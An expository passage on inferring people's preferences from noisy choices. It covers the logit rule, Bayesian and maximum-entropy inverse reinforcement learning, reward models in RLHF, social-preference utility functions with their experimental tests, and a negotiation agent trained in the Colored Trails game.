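In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir extended the logit rule to sequential tasks. They replaced the utility with the total discounted reward the person can expect if she takes the action and then behaves perfectly. They also assumed that her policy stays the same over time, so the observer can multiply the probabilities of her actions. They explicitly ruled out a person who deviates at a fixed rate to explore.

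The observer combines this likelihood with a prior over reward functions to get the posterior, which gives the probability of each reward function after seeing the behaviour. A choice that contradicts a reward function makes it less probable but doesn't eliminate it, as it would in Chajewska and colleagues' method. The posterior is too complicated to compute directly, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm samples reward functions with a random walk that reaches the probable ones more often, then averages the samples. They proved that the best policy for this average reward function loses the least value in expectation under the posterior.

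Ng and Russell's method is a special case of Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method. If the person's policy is optimal and fully known, and the prior favours rewards close to zero, it returns the most probable reward function. Ramachandran and Amir compared the two methods on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect simulated agent. One was a learner that they stopped before it reached the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the rewards more accurately, even though neither agent was built to follow the logit rule.

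Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential formula to whole routes instead of single actions. They began with Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the total amount of each feature that the person collects. Many mixtures of routes have the same totals, so they chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. This mixture favours some routes over others only as far as the totals require. When each action has only one possible result, the probability of a route under this mixture is proportional to exp(its total reward). As with the responder, the gradient is the observed total of each feature minus the expected total.

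A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find how often a driver will use each road.

Applying the rule to whole routes can give different predictions from applying it to each action. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two share their first stretch of road. The route model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model that Ramachandran and Amir used divides the probability at the first junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues count this as a flaw, because equally good routes should be equally likely. But if the two routes that share a stretch are near copies, like the red and blue buses, the unequal split may be the better prediction.

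They tested both models on 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Each model learned from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the rest from their starting points and destinations.

| Model | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Logit rule for each action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
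| Maximum entropy over routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The gains in matching are modest. The maximum entropy model has a clearer advantage over the action-based model in the probability it gives to the route a driver took, which is nearly three times as high on a typical trip. Maximum margin planning does not give such probabilities.

### Why noise is informative

A person who never deviates reveals only the order of her preferences. If the responder always accepted both 4 and 3 dollars, an observer would know that each is better than nothing, but not how much better. Under the logit rule, the observer can turn the formula round and read the difference in utility from the frequency:

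*d* = (1/λ) × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

With λ = 1, accepting nine times out of ten implies a utility difference of 2.20, six out of ten implies 0.41, and two out of ten implies −1.39. Her hesitation over 3 dollars, which made the inference fail under strict maximisation, now shows that she is close to indifferent.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this for people who compare two stretches of behaviour. If people choose by the logit rule with a known sensitivity, unlimited comparisons determine every reward except those for events that cannot happen. Comparisons without noise never determine the scale of the rewards, and in some tasks they reveal too little for the observer to work out the best policy.

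Skalse and colleagues stress that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. If someone accepts an offer 99.9 percent of the time, the implied difference in utility between accepting and rejecting is 6.9 under the logit rule at λ = 1 but 5.6 under a probit rule with equal spread. We can infer the order of the options much more safely than the size of the differences in utility.

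In sequential tasks, even perfect knowledge of the logit probabilities is not enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a person who maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her actions varied, which leads her to choose by a logit rule. They proved that for any value one cares to assign to each state, exactly one reward function explains her behaviour:

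reward of an action in a state = (1/λ) × ln(probability of the action) + value of the state − γ × expected value of the next state

Her choices don't determine her rewards, because there are more rewards than independent choice probabilities. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *nk* rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so her behaviour supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, which is *n* too few. An action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and only the sum of the two can be inferred from her choices.

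Suppose the woman who decides each morning between the coast and town now picks the coast 80 percent of the time. She may enjoy the drive there, which is an immediate reward, or being there, which comes one step later and is therefore discounted. Both explanations fit her choices equally well. If her discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.45, she would care half as much about the next step. She would still choose the coast 80 percent of the time if she likes the drive, but only 67 percent of the time if she likes being there.

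Cao and colleagues proved that this works in general. Observing someone's choices under the same rewards but with two discount factors, or in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, determines the reward function up to an added constant. Changing the environment is usually more practical, since an experimenter cannot easily alter how patient somebody is. This problem does not arise for the ultimatum responder, because nothing follows her decision.

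People seem to expect this kind of noise in each other. In another experiment, Jern and colleagues showed 30 people eight pairs of choices and asked which chooser liked a certain sweet more. In some pairs, the only difference was that one chooser had made the same choice several times. If people always maximised their utility, the repetitions would add no evidence, and a model based on strict maximisation predicted a tie in all eight pairs. In every pair, the participants' average judgement favoured the same chooser as the logit model did. This is evidence of what people assume about others' choices, but not of how others really choose. *The Child as Econometrician* applies similar reasoning to children who watch a toy squirrel pick the same object five times. The squirrel's picks are evidence of a preference only if it could have picked something else.

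### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models use the two-option formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. From these comparisons the developers train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a number, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The assumed link between the numbers and the annotators' choices is

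probability of preferring answer A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

This is the responder's choice rule, with two answers in place of accepting and refusing. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives it as McFadden did, by adding a Gumbel shock to the annotator's utility for each answer. Training finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, the same method used for the thirty answers. According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), the formula misses some nuances of human decisions but captures the important fact that people err more when two options are close in value.

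The same formula covers other kinds of feedback if the observer treats each as a choice from a set. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds in this way. For instance, a rating is a choice from a scale, and a demonstration is a choice from everything the person could have done. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) notes that as β grows without limit, a demonstration becomes a strict statement that the person prefers what she did to every alternative. This gives the same inequalities as the early methods.

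### How noisy to assume people are

No single sensitivity fits all of a person's choices. With *w* = 1 and λ = 1, the responder would choose 1 dollar over 2 dollars 27 percent of the time even with no other player involved, which is hard to believe. Jern and colleagues likewise doubt that anyone would choose at random between 10 and 20 dollars. The responder's sensitivity describes how she makes a hard choice between money and fairness, and it need not apply to easier choices.

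Researchers have nevertheless often set β to 1 or another fixed value for all kinds of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues instead estimated β separately for each kind. They gave the person a known reward function, asked for feedback based on it, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. In simulations of very noisy people, the estimated β led to much better results than the default of 1 and nearly the same results as the true value.

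They also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. For example, with the right utility function and λ = 1, the responder's one refusal of 4 dollars has a probability of about 6 percent. If the observer assumes λ = 3, the probability falls to about 1 in 4,400, and the observer may abandon the right utility function because of one slip. But if the person never errs, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the observer assumes. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. With few demonstrations, the method worked best when the expert's assumed rationality was slightly below its true level.

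The most useful kind of feedback also depends on β. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when people are highly rational, but less informative when people are very noisy. A noisy person choosing among all her options will often pick one that reveals little, while the observer can design a comparison so that either answer is useful.

They then tried the method on seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and also answered comparisons. Estimating β improved what the program learned from the demonstrations but made no real difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people are too few to say how large these effects are in general, but the pattern agrees with the simulations.

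More recent work lets β vary within one kind of feedback. Several researchers give each annotator a separate β, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that this still describes each person with one number that is the same in every context. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets β depend on the context and estimates it together with the rewards. This requires fixing part of the scale in advance, because a more reliable annotator and a larger difference in reward would otherwise look the same.

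*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets β separately for every comparison. A language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice, and β is lowered from 1 towards 0 as that estimate rises. At 0 the comparison has no effect on the reward model. In the main tests, the biased answer won three quarters of the comparisons, yet the method produced models that favoured biased answers significantly less often than ordinary training did. The researchers constructed these comparisons from test questions with known biases, so the result does not show how well the method would work on the judgements of real annotators. The method also depends on the language model to detect the bias, because a low β only reduces the weight given to a choice and does not indicate the direction of the bias.

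## Putting other people's payoffs into the utility function

The logit rule describes the responder's thirty answers well only because her utility function includes how much less she gets than the proposer. If an observer fixes the envy parameter at 0, the best-fitting weight on money implies that she accepts 2 dollars 59 percent of the time, although she accepted that offer only two times out of ten. Changing the sensitivity cannot bring the predicted rate below half. Her utility must depend on the proposer's money in some way, and economists have proposed several utility functions of this kind, which imply different behaviour.

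### The main forms

In the formulas below, *x* is the chooser's own money and *y* is the other person's. The simplest form is linear altruism:

utility = *x* + *b* × *y*

The weight *b* is positive for someone who likes others to do well and negative for someone who likes them to do badly.

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assumed instead that people dislike unequal outcomes:

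utility = *x* − *a* × (the amount she is behind) − *g* × (the amount she is ahead)

Here *a* is the envy parameter from the running example and *g* is the guilt parameter. The names are only labels, since a person can be ahead without having done anything wrong. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that *g* is at least 0 and below 1, and that *a* is at least as large as *g*. Someone with *g* above 1 would throw away her own money just to reduce her lead.

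They chose a distribution of parameters to match earlier ultimatum experiments, in which the envy parameter *a* is 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.5 for 30 percent, 1 for 30 percent and 4 for 10 percent. A responder with this utility refuses any share below *a*/(1 + 2*a*), so the first group refuses nothing, and the others refuse offers below 25, 33 and 44 percent respectively. With *a* = 0.6, as in the running example, the cutoff is 27 percent.

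In the model of Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC*, people care about their own payoff and their relative standing. A common version for two people is

utility = *x* − *c* × (*x*/(*x* + *y*) − ½)²

Doubling both payoffs doubles the gap between them, which matters to Fehr and Schmidt's chooser, but it leaves the shares unchanged.

Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), assumed that people care about everyone's payoff, but more about those who have less. For two people this becomes

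utility = (1 − *v*) × *x* + *v* × *y*

where *v* is larger when the chooser is ahead than when she is behind. Fehr and Schmidt's function fits the same mould, as Collins shows in *Distribution*. Their *v* equals *g* when she is ahead and −*a* when she is behind. With two people, then, the two models disagree only about someone who has more than the chooser. Charness and Rabin's chooser is still glad when he gains, while Fehr and Schmidt's minds.

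Andreoni and Miller, in *Giving According to GARP* (2002), used a form with constant elasticity of substitution:

utility = (*s* × *xʳ* + (1 − *s*) × *yʳ*)^(1/*r*)

The weight the chooser puts on her own money is *s*. At *r* = 1 the utility function is linear altruism again, and as *r* falls she cares more about keeping the two payoffs balanced.

Suppose she must choose between option A, which gives each person 10 dollars, and option B, which gives her 9 dollars and the other person 18.

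| Utility function | Parameters | Utility of A | Utility of B | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | none | 10 | 9 | A |
| Linear altruism | *b* = 0.2 | 12 | 12.6 | B |
| Fehr–Schmidt form | *a* = 0.6, *g* = 0.3 | 10 | 3.6 | A |
| Bolton–Ockenfels form | *c* = 20 | 10 | 8.4 | A |
| Charness–Rabin form | *v* = 0.4 ahead, 0.2 behind | 10 | 10.8 | B |
| Constant elasticity | *s* = 0.8, *r* = 0.5 | 10 | 10.6 | B |

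The choice of A stays the same for every positive envy parameter and every positive *c*. The constant-elasticity chooser could choose either option. With *s* = 0.8, she is indifferent at *r* = −1 and takes A if *r* is lower.

The forms divide differently when she stays ahead under both options. If she can have 12 dollars and leave the other person 2, or have 11 and leave him 5, the linear altruist takes the 12, as a selfish person would. With the parameters in the table, the other four social forms all assign higher utility to taking the 11.

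### Motives that a fixed sum cannot separate

The standard experiment on social preferences is the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say, so fear of refusal cannot explain a gift. But Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2026), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, point out a flaw in the usual version. The sum is fixed, so every dollar the dictator gives away both raises the other person's payoff and narrows the gap between them.

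A dictator with 10 dollars gives away *k* dollars, up to half. If she dislikes being ahead, with *g* = 0.3, her utility is 7 − 0.4*k*. If she is a linear altruist with *b* = 0.6, it is 10 − 0.4*k*. Choices depend only on differences in utility between options, so the constant gap of 3 has no effect, and the two types behave identically under both strict maximisation and the logit rule. Even unlimited data of this kind would not tell them apart, but choices that vary the total would. Offered 6 dollars each, or 6 for herself and 10 for the other person, the altruist takes the second option, while someone who dislikes inequality takes the first.

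The running example has a similar gap. The responder's utility of accepting is her money minus 0.6 times the amount she is behind. When she is behind, this equals 1.6 times her money minus 0.6 times the proposer's money. Both formulas give 0.6 for the offer of 3 dollars, and they also agree on the other two offers. The observer therefore cannot tell from her thirty answers whether she dislikes being behind or dislikes the proposer having money. The observer would need choices in which she is ahead, such as whether he gets 2 dollars or 6 when she gets 6 either way. She would prefer that he get 2 if she dislikes his having money, and would not care if she only dislikes being behind.

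### A search through 526 utility functions

Stanley and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these motives. In each round, a student chose between two options, each with a payoff for herself and one for another student. The experimenters drew all four payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different choices. The 73 participants played online in groups of four to eight, taking turns at choosing and predicting what somebody else would choose. Each gave about 120 responses and had eight seconds for each.

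The researchers then built 526 candidate utility functions by switching 17 features on or off, such as separate terms for envy and guilt. They combined each with a logit choice rule, fitted it to each participant, and ranked the candidates by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for extra parameters to a measure of misfit. The winner has seven parameters:

utility of an option = *w* × (own gain)^*p*₁ + *b* × (other's gain)^*p*₂ − *a* × (amount behind)^*p*₃ − *g* × (amount ahead)^*p*₃

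A gain is how much more a person gets from this option than from the alternative. The exponents let large amounts count more or less than proportionally.

| Utility function | Rank among 526 | BIC points behind the winner | Share of possible improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-parameter form | 1 | 0 | 95.4% |
| Constant elasticity | 255 | 1,847 | 41.2% |
| Charness–Rabin form | 268 | 1,934 | 38.4% |
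| Linear altruism | 273 | 1,951 | 37.8% |
| Fehr–Schmidt form | 292 | 2,118 | 32.5% |
| Bolton–Ockenfels form | 454 | 3,136 | 0.1% |

The last column compares each form with an ideal in which every participant gets whichever of the 526 functions suits her best.

The runner-up was 17 points behind, and researchers usually treat a difference of 10 as decisive. But the ranking probably favours complicated functions, because Stanley and colleagues fitted separate parameters to each of the 73 participants but counted each parameter only once in the penalty. If we count every participant's parameters, the winner's penalty rises from about 62 to about 4,500, and its total from 5,113 to about 9,570. The best function then has only two parameters, a weight on the other person's payoff and one exponent for both payoffs, and its total is about 7,150.

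The researchers checked their procedure on simulated participants. When the participants had the seven-parameter utility function, the procedure reliably identified it once each had played more than 76 games. The procedure could still choose too many parameters for people with simpler utility functions. The two-parameter form beats all the classic ones even under the heavier penalty, so the evidence for curvature is stronger than the evidence for seven separate parameters.

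### What the choosers wanted and what others expected

The fitted averages for the seven-parameter form are as follows.

| Parameter | Choosers | Predictors' initial beliefs about choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff (*w*) | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Other's payoff (*b*) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Envy (*a*) | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Guilt (*g*) | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Exponent on own gain | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| Exponent on other's gain | 1.34 | 0.85 |
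| Exponent on inequality | 1.38 | 0.94 |

Stanley and colleagues report that people weigh their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. This figure is the average of individual ratios for only 30 choosers, who remained after the researchers excluded anyone with a negative weight on either payoff. A few people who barely care about others can greatly raise such an average. In the same group, the weight on a chooser's own payoff averaged 75.5 percent of the combined weight, or about three to one.

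A third of the choosers put a negative weight on the other person's payoff, and 11 percent put a negative weight on their own. Stanley and colleagues take this as evidence that malice is more common than earlier work suggested. But the choosers were students collecting points under time pressure for course credit, so some of the negative weights may come from careless answers. Participants could also meet the same partner again, so some apparent malice may have been retaliation.

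The predictors expected choosers to be more envious than guilty, but the fitted weights were higher for guilt than for envy. The predictors do not seem to have assumed that others were like themselves, since none of the correlations between participants' own parameters and their expectations was significant.

In a separate experiment on how people form such expectations, Stanley and colleagues asked 83 participants to watch four computer-controlled choosers and predict their next choices, 160 times in all. One chooser valued both payoffs equally, one valued only its own, one sought a high payoff for itself and a low one for the other player, and one avoided payoffs for itself. The researchers modelled each participant as a Bayesian observer who infers the weights *w* and *b* by assuming that choices follow the logit rule.

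They scored each model by its misfit to the participants' predictions, where lower is better. The Bayesian model scored 5,811, a model that never learns 10,684, and random guessing 13,272. They also tried over 15,000 models in which the observer recognises only a few types of people, and the best of these scored about 8,470. A model that began with the four true types and their true frequencies scored 17,381, worse than guessing. So participants seem to have placed the choosers on a continuous scale, even though there were only four types of chooser. The comparison covers only two weights and does not test whether real people's preferences fall into types.

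### Is guilt stronger than envy?

Fehr and Schmidt assumed that envy is at least as strong as guilt, but Stanley and colleagues found that 68 percent of their choosers had a larger guilt parameter than envy parameter. To check this, they compared two simple choosers without exponents, an envious one with *a* = 0.75 and *g* = 0.25 and a guilty one with these values swapped. The guilty chooser fitted the data better when the researchers assumed a high weight on own payoff and little altruism, and the envious one fitted better in the opposite case.

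This is because, without exponents, adding the same number to *w* and *g* and subtracting it from *b* and *a* leaves every utility unchanged. An envious chooser with *w* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.55 therefore behaves exactly like a guilty one with *w* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.05. If a function contains both altruism and inequality terms, only the curvature makes it possible to tell whether envy or guilt is larger. In simulations of the seven-parameter form, the correlation between true and recovered values was 0.71 for envy and 0.60 for guilt, but below 0.4 for two of the three exponents.

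The weights the chooser puts on the other person's payoff when she is ahead and when she is behind do not have this problem. If we ignore the exponents, the average parameters imply a weight of 0.30 on someone who has less and 0.03 on someone who has more. In Fehr and Schmidt's form, these are roughly a guilt parameter of 0.42 and an envy parameter of −0.04.

These values are less unusual than they look. In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) collected 145 estimates of envy and 144 of guilt from 40 articles that used Fehr and Schmidt's model. The weighted average was 0.467 for envy (95 percent interval 0.302 to 0.642) and 0.331 for guilt (0.266 to 0.396). The difference is not statistically significant, and correcting for possible publication bias reverses it, giving 0.34 for envy and 0.40 for guilt. The estimates also depend heavily on the task.

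| Task | Envy: mean | Envy: median | Guilt: mean | Guilt: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which other players also act | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Choices by one person alone | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Stanley and colleagues' participants chose alone, and in such tasks guilt usually exceeds envy. The traditional ordering comes from games like the ultimatum game.

### Direct tests of the classic models

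In *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences and a New Model*, Cox and Sadiraj looked for choices that a whole class of models rules out, rather than estimating parameters. In their first experiment, two people each had 15 dollars, including a fee for turning up. One could give the other up to 10 dollars, and the experimenters tripled every dollar she gave. Any gift left her with less than the other person, so Fehr and Schmidt's model and Bolton and Ockenfels' model both rule out giving. Yet 19 of 30 people gave something. The average gift of 3.60 dollars left the giver with 11.40 and the recipient with 25.80.

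Fehr and Schmidt's formula can fit these gifts if we drop their restriction on its parameters. Giving 1 dollar costs the giver 1 dollar and puts her 4 dollars further behind the other person, so it raises her utility if *a* is below −0.25. But a negative envy parameter means she likes the other person to gain even when he has more, which is altruism rather than a dislike of inequality.

Two further experiments tested Charness and Rabin's model for larger groups:

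utility = (1 − γ) × own payoff + γ × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff]

Here γ is the weight on the social terms, not a discount factor, and δ divides that weight between the poorest person's payoff and the total payoff. The dictator received 15 dollars whatever she chose, and decided only what three other people got.

| Experiment | Payoffs to the other three | Lowest | Total, with the dictator | Chosen by |
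|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 5, 11, 11 | 5 | 42 | 5 of 33 |
| Second | 5, 20, 20 | 5 | 60 | 23 of 33 |
| Second | 5, 7, 38 | 5 | 65 | 5 of 33 |
| Third | 5, 20, 20 | 5 | 60 | 2 of 32 |
| Third | 8, 17, 20 | 8 | 60 | 28 of 32 |
| Third | 9, 10, 26 | 9 | 60 | 2 of 32 |

The model predicts that anyone with a positive γ will choose the last option in each experiment. Few people chose it, probably because it takes a lot from someone in the middle to benefit someone else. This counts against the exact formula more than against the motive it describes, since 28 of 32 people raised the lowest payoff from 5 to 8. In a 2005 draft, Cox and Sadiraj themselves note that a nonlinear version of the model could fit the first experiment.

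Their proposal, egocentric altruism, resembles Andreoni and Miller's form. Utility rises with everyone's payoff, extra money counts for less the more a person already has, and the chooser favours herself over others. They cite Andreoni and Miller's finding that 98 percent of participants in many dictator games were consistent enough for some utility function over both payoffs to explain their choices. The diminishing value of others' money conflicts with the exponents above 1 that Stanley and colleagues found, although those exponents concern small differences in points.

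A fourth experiment repeated the first, but the dictator could also take up to 5 dollars from the other person. Of 32 people, 22 took money and only 3 gave any. Egocentric altruism allows the same person to give in the first experiment and take in the fourth. For example, someone with an exponent of 0.5 who puts half as much weight on the other person as on herself gives 4 dollars when she can only give, because each dollar becomes three, and takes 5 when she can also take. Another explanation is that people follow a norm that depends on the options. Giving nothing is the meanest option in the first experiment, but taking money is meaner in the fourth.

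### Intentions, reciprocity and norms

Egocentric altruism cannot explain why anyone refuses money in the ultimatum game. It assumes that utility rises with both players' payoffs, so accepting money is always better than refusing it, which leaves both players with nothing. Cox and Sadiraj therefore planned to let the weight on another person's payoff depend on how kindly that person has acted.

A general objection to all the formulas above is that they assign the same utility to 2 dollars for her and 8 for him however the split came about. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher tested whether responders do the same by changing what else the proposer could have offered. About 44 percent of responders refused 2 out of 10 when he could have offered an equal split, but only about 9 percent did when his only alternative was to keep everything. No utility function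 over the two final payoffs can produce this difference.

Nunnari and Pozzi's comparison of tasks fits the objection. They suggest that envy estimates from games are larger because they also capture reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness and punish unkindness. Some models in their sample add separate parameters for reciprocity. Other motives are harder to include in a model because they depend on beliefs. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, review evidence that people also care about their image and about disappointing others' expectations.

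People care about outcomes even when those outcomes reveal nothing about intentions. In Falk and colleagues' experiment, about 18 percent of responders refused 2 dollars even when the proposer had no other option. Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, found that outcomes also mattered in a trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another, who can then share the proceeds or keep them. When Stringhi doubled the first player's initial allocation, the rate of sharing fell from 44.1 to 20.3 percent, as we would expect if people dislike having less than others.

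An observer can therefore use an outcome-based utility function, but parameters estimated in one setting may not hold in another. The responder's envy parameter of 0.6, for example, may include anger at a proposer who could have offered more. An observer who used it to predict her choice as a dictator in Cox and Sadiraj's first experiment would expect her to give nothing, although most people there gave something.

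## A negotiation study that combined social preferences with noisy choice

In the experiments described so far, people mostly chose between a few fixed splits of money. Gal and colleagues wanted their program to negotiate with strangers over many possible trades. They gave it a model of people that combines a social utility function with noisy choice.

### The game

The program played Colored Trails, a board game that Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus designed for research on negotiation. (Researchers still use it: *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) adapts it to test agents built on language models.) In the 2004 version, two players each have a piece on a board of four by four coloured squares, and one square is the goal. Each player receives four coloured chips at random. To move onto a neighbouring square, a player must hand in a chip of that square's colour,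 so someone with the wrong colours needs to trade. The scoring rule is:

- 100 points for reaching the goal
- 5 points for each chip left over
- minus 10 points for each square between the player's final position and the goal

A player's score depends only on her own performance. The proposer may offer any of his chips for any of the responder's. With eight chips between them, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide them. The responder can accept or refuse, but can't make a counter-offer. If she refuses, or if he makes no offer, both play on with their original chips and get their no-deal scores. Unlike in the ultimatum game, these scores are often unequal, so the responder may start well ahead or well behind.

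The researchers used only boards where at least one player could reach the goal after a trade, and where the two players could not both reach it without trading.

### Four features of an offer

The responder's utility from accepting is a weighted sum of four features. The table shows their values for two offers from the same game, in which the no-deal scores were 75 for the proposer and 150 for the responder.

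| Feature | Definition | Proposer 170, responder 170 | Proposer 180, responder 155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual benefit | Responder's gain over no deal | 20 | 5 |
| Aggregate utility | Both players' gains added together | 115 | 110 |
| Advantage of outcome | Responder's final score minus proposer's | 0 | −25 |
| Advantage of trade | Responder's gain minus proposer's gain | −75 | −100 |

(The published scoring rule cannot produce these scores. Under it nobody could get more than 135 points, so the games as played must have awarded points that the paper leaves out.)

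Gal and colleagues treated individual benefit as a measure of self-interest and aggregate utility as a measure of concern for the group. The two advantages measure inequality, but if their weights are positive, the responder always prefers a larger lead. No choice of weights makes her dislike both being ahead and being behind, so the model leaves out the aversion to inequality that Fehr and Schmidt proposed.

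If the responder cares how far ahead she finishes, her decision should depend on how much the trade changes her lead, which is advantage of trade. Advantage of outcome counts her whole lead after the trade, without subtracting the lead she would keep by refusing. A positive weight on it therefore makes a responder who starts far ahead more willing to accept any offer, which looks more like generosity towards someone worse off than a wish to win.

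### Noise and types

A utility of 0 means that the responder is indifferent. The chance that she accepts follows the sigmoid, the logit rule for two options:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−utility))

There is no separate sensitivity λ, because the size of the weights does the same job.

Gal and colleagues allowed for error partly because people make mistakes and act capriciously, and partly because they expected each person's utility function to differ slightly from the one the model assigns, so that some choices would contradict the model even without a mistake. A mistake is unlikely to recur in the same form, but a person whose utility function differs from the model's will contradict it in the same way repeatedly. The sigmoid represents both as random error that is independent from one offer to the next.

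The study assigned utility functions to types of people. A single function for everyone would fit many people badly, while a separate function for each person would require many games with that person and couldn't be used to predict strangers' choices. The study's mixture model assumes a few types, each with its own four weights and share of the population. The observer never sees which type a responder belongs to.

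### Learning the weights

The data are a list of offers with the responder's answer to each, where *y* is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal. The researchers first rescaled every feature to run from −1 for its smallest value in the data to 1 for its largest. They chose starting values for the shares and weights, and then the algorithm repeated three steps:

1. **Guess the type behind each answer.** The posterior probability of a type is its share multiplied by the probability it gave to the actual answer, divided by the sum of these products over all types.
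2. **Update the shares.** A type's new share is its average posterior probability over all the answers.
3. **Update the weights.** For each type, add to each weight: learning rate × sum over answers of (posterior of the type) × (*y* − P(accept)) × (value of the feature).

The third step follows the slope of the log-likelihood, as in the fit to the running example's thirty answers, but it weights each answer's contribution to a type by the probability that the type produced it.

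Suppose one type has a share of 0.36 and would accept an offer with probability 0.9, while a second type has a share of 0.64 and would accept it with probability 0.2. If the responder accepts, multiplying each share by its probability gives 0.324 and 0.128, so the posterior of the first type is 0.72. Acceptance was already likely for this type, so its weights hardly change. The feature values are multiplied by 0.72 × 0.1, or about 0.07. For the second type, the multiplier is 0.28 × 0.8, or about 0.23. If the responder refuses, the multipliers are about −0.06 and −0.19, and the weights move in the opposite direction.

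In the printed rule, the error term is 1 minus the probability of the actual answer, which is correct for acceptances. For refusals, this term equals P(accept) and needs a minus sign, because otherwise every refusal would make similar offers look more attractive. *Predicting People’s Bidding Behavior in Negotiation* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2006) gives the correct sign for a closely related algorithm, so the omission is probably a notation error.

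In *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks*, a later account of the study, Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2010) add that they stopped training once the fit to held-out games no longer improved, after about 20 passes through the data.

### Choosing what to offer

The program proposes the trade with the highest expected score for itself:

expected score = sum over types of share × [P(accept) × proposer's score after the trade + (1 − P(accept)) × proposer's no-deal score]

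The social terms affect the program's proposal only by changing the responder's chance of accepting, because the program puts no value on her score. In the game from the table, the proposer gains 95 points over no deal if he asks for 170 and 105 if he asks for 180. Asking for 180 is better only if the responder is more than 95/105, or about 90 percent, as likely to accept as she would be if he asked for 170. The program proposed 170 each, so it must have estimated that asking for the extra 10 points would reduce the chance of a deal by about a tenth or more.

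### The experiment

The researchers recruited 42 people. In the first phase, 32 of them played each other in two sessions of 16. Each person played 12 games, with a new board every time, and earned a cent for every point. This phase produced 192 games for training.

The other ten participants tested the result in two groups of five. In each round, one person and three programs made proposals on identical boards, and the group's other four members responded. Responders believed that every proposal came from a person. One program used the learned model. The Nash equilibrium program proposed the trade that gained it the most without leaving the responder worse off, which is the best offer to make to someone who cares only about her own score and never errs. The Nash bargaining program proposed the trade with the largest product of the two players' gains, and made no offer if no trade would help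 both.

| Proposer | Total score over 21 games | Accepted | Refused | No offer made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| People | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The learned model earned 37 percent more than the Nash equilibrium program, a difference significant at the 5 percent level. It earned 18 percent more than people did, but this was significant only at the 10 percent level. The 2004 paper gives no significance level for the comparison with Nash bargaining, but Gal and colleagues reported in 2010 that the difference was significant at the 5 percent level.

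The program reached as many agreements as the human proposers, so its lead must have come from better terms or a better choice of which deals to pursue. It made the same offer as the human proposer in 4 of the 21 games, compared with 2 for the Nash bargaining program and none for the Nash equilibrium program.

In the game from the table, the learned model and the human proposer both proposed 170 points for each player, and the responders accepted. The Nash bargaining program proposed 150 for itself and 190 for the responder, who also accepted. The Nash equilibrium program proposed 180 for itself and 155 for the responder, who refused, although she would have gained 5 points. (The 2010 account puts her score at 160, a gain of 10.) Gal and colleagues infer that responders cared about equal outcomes.

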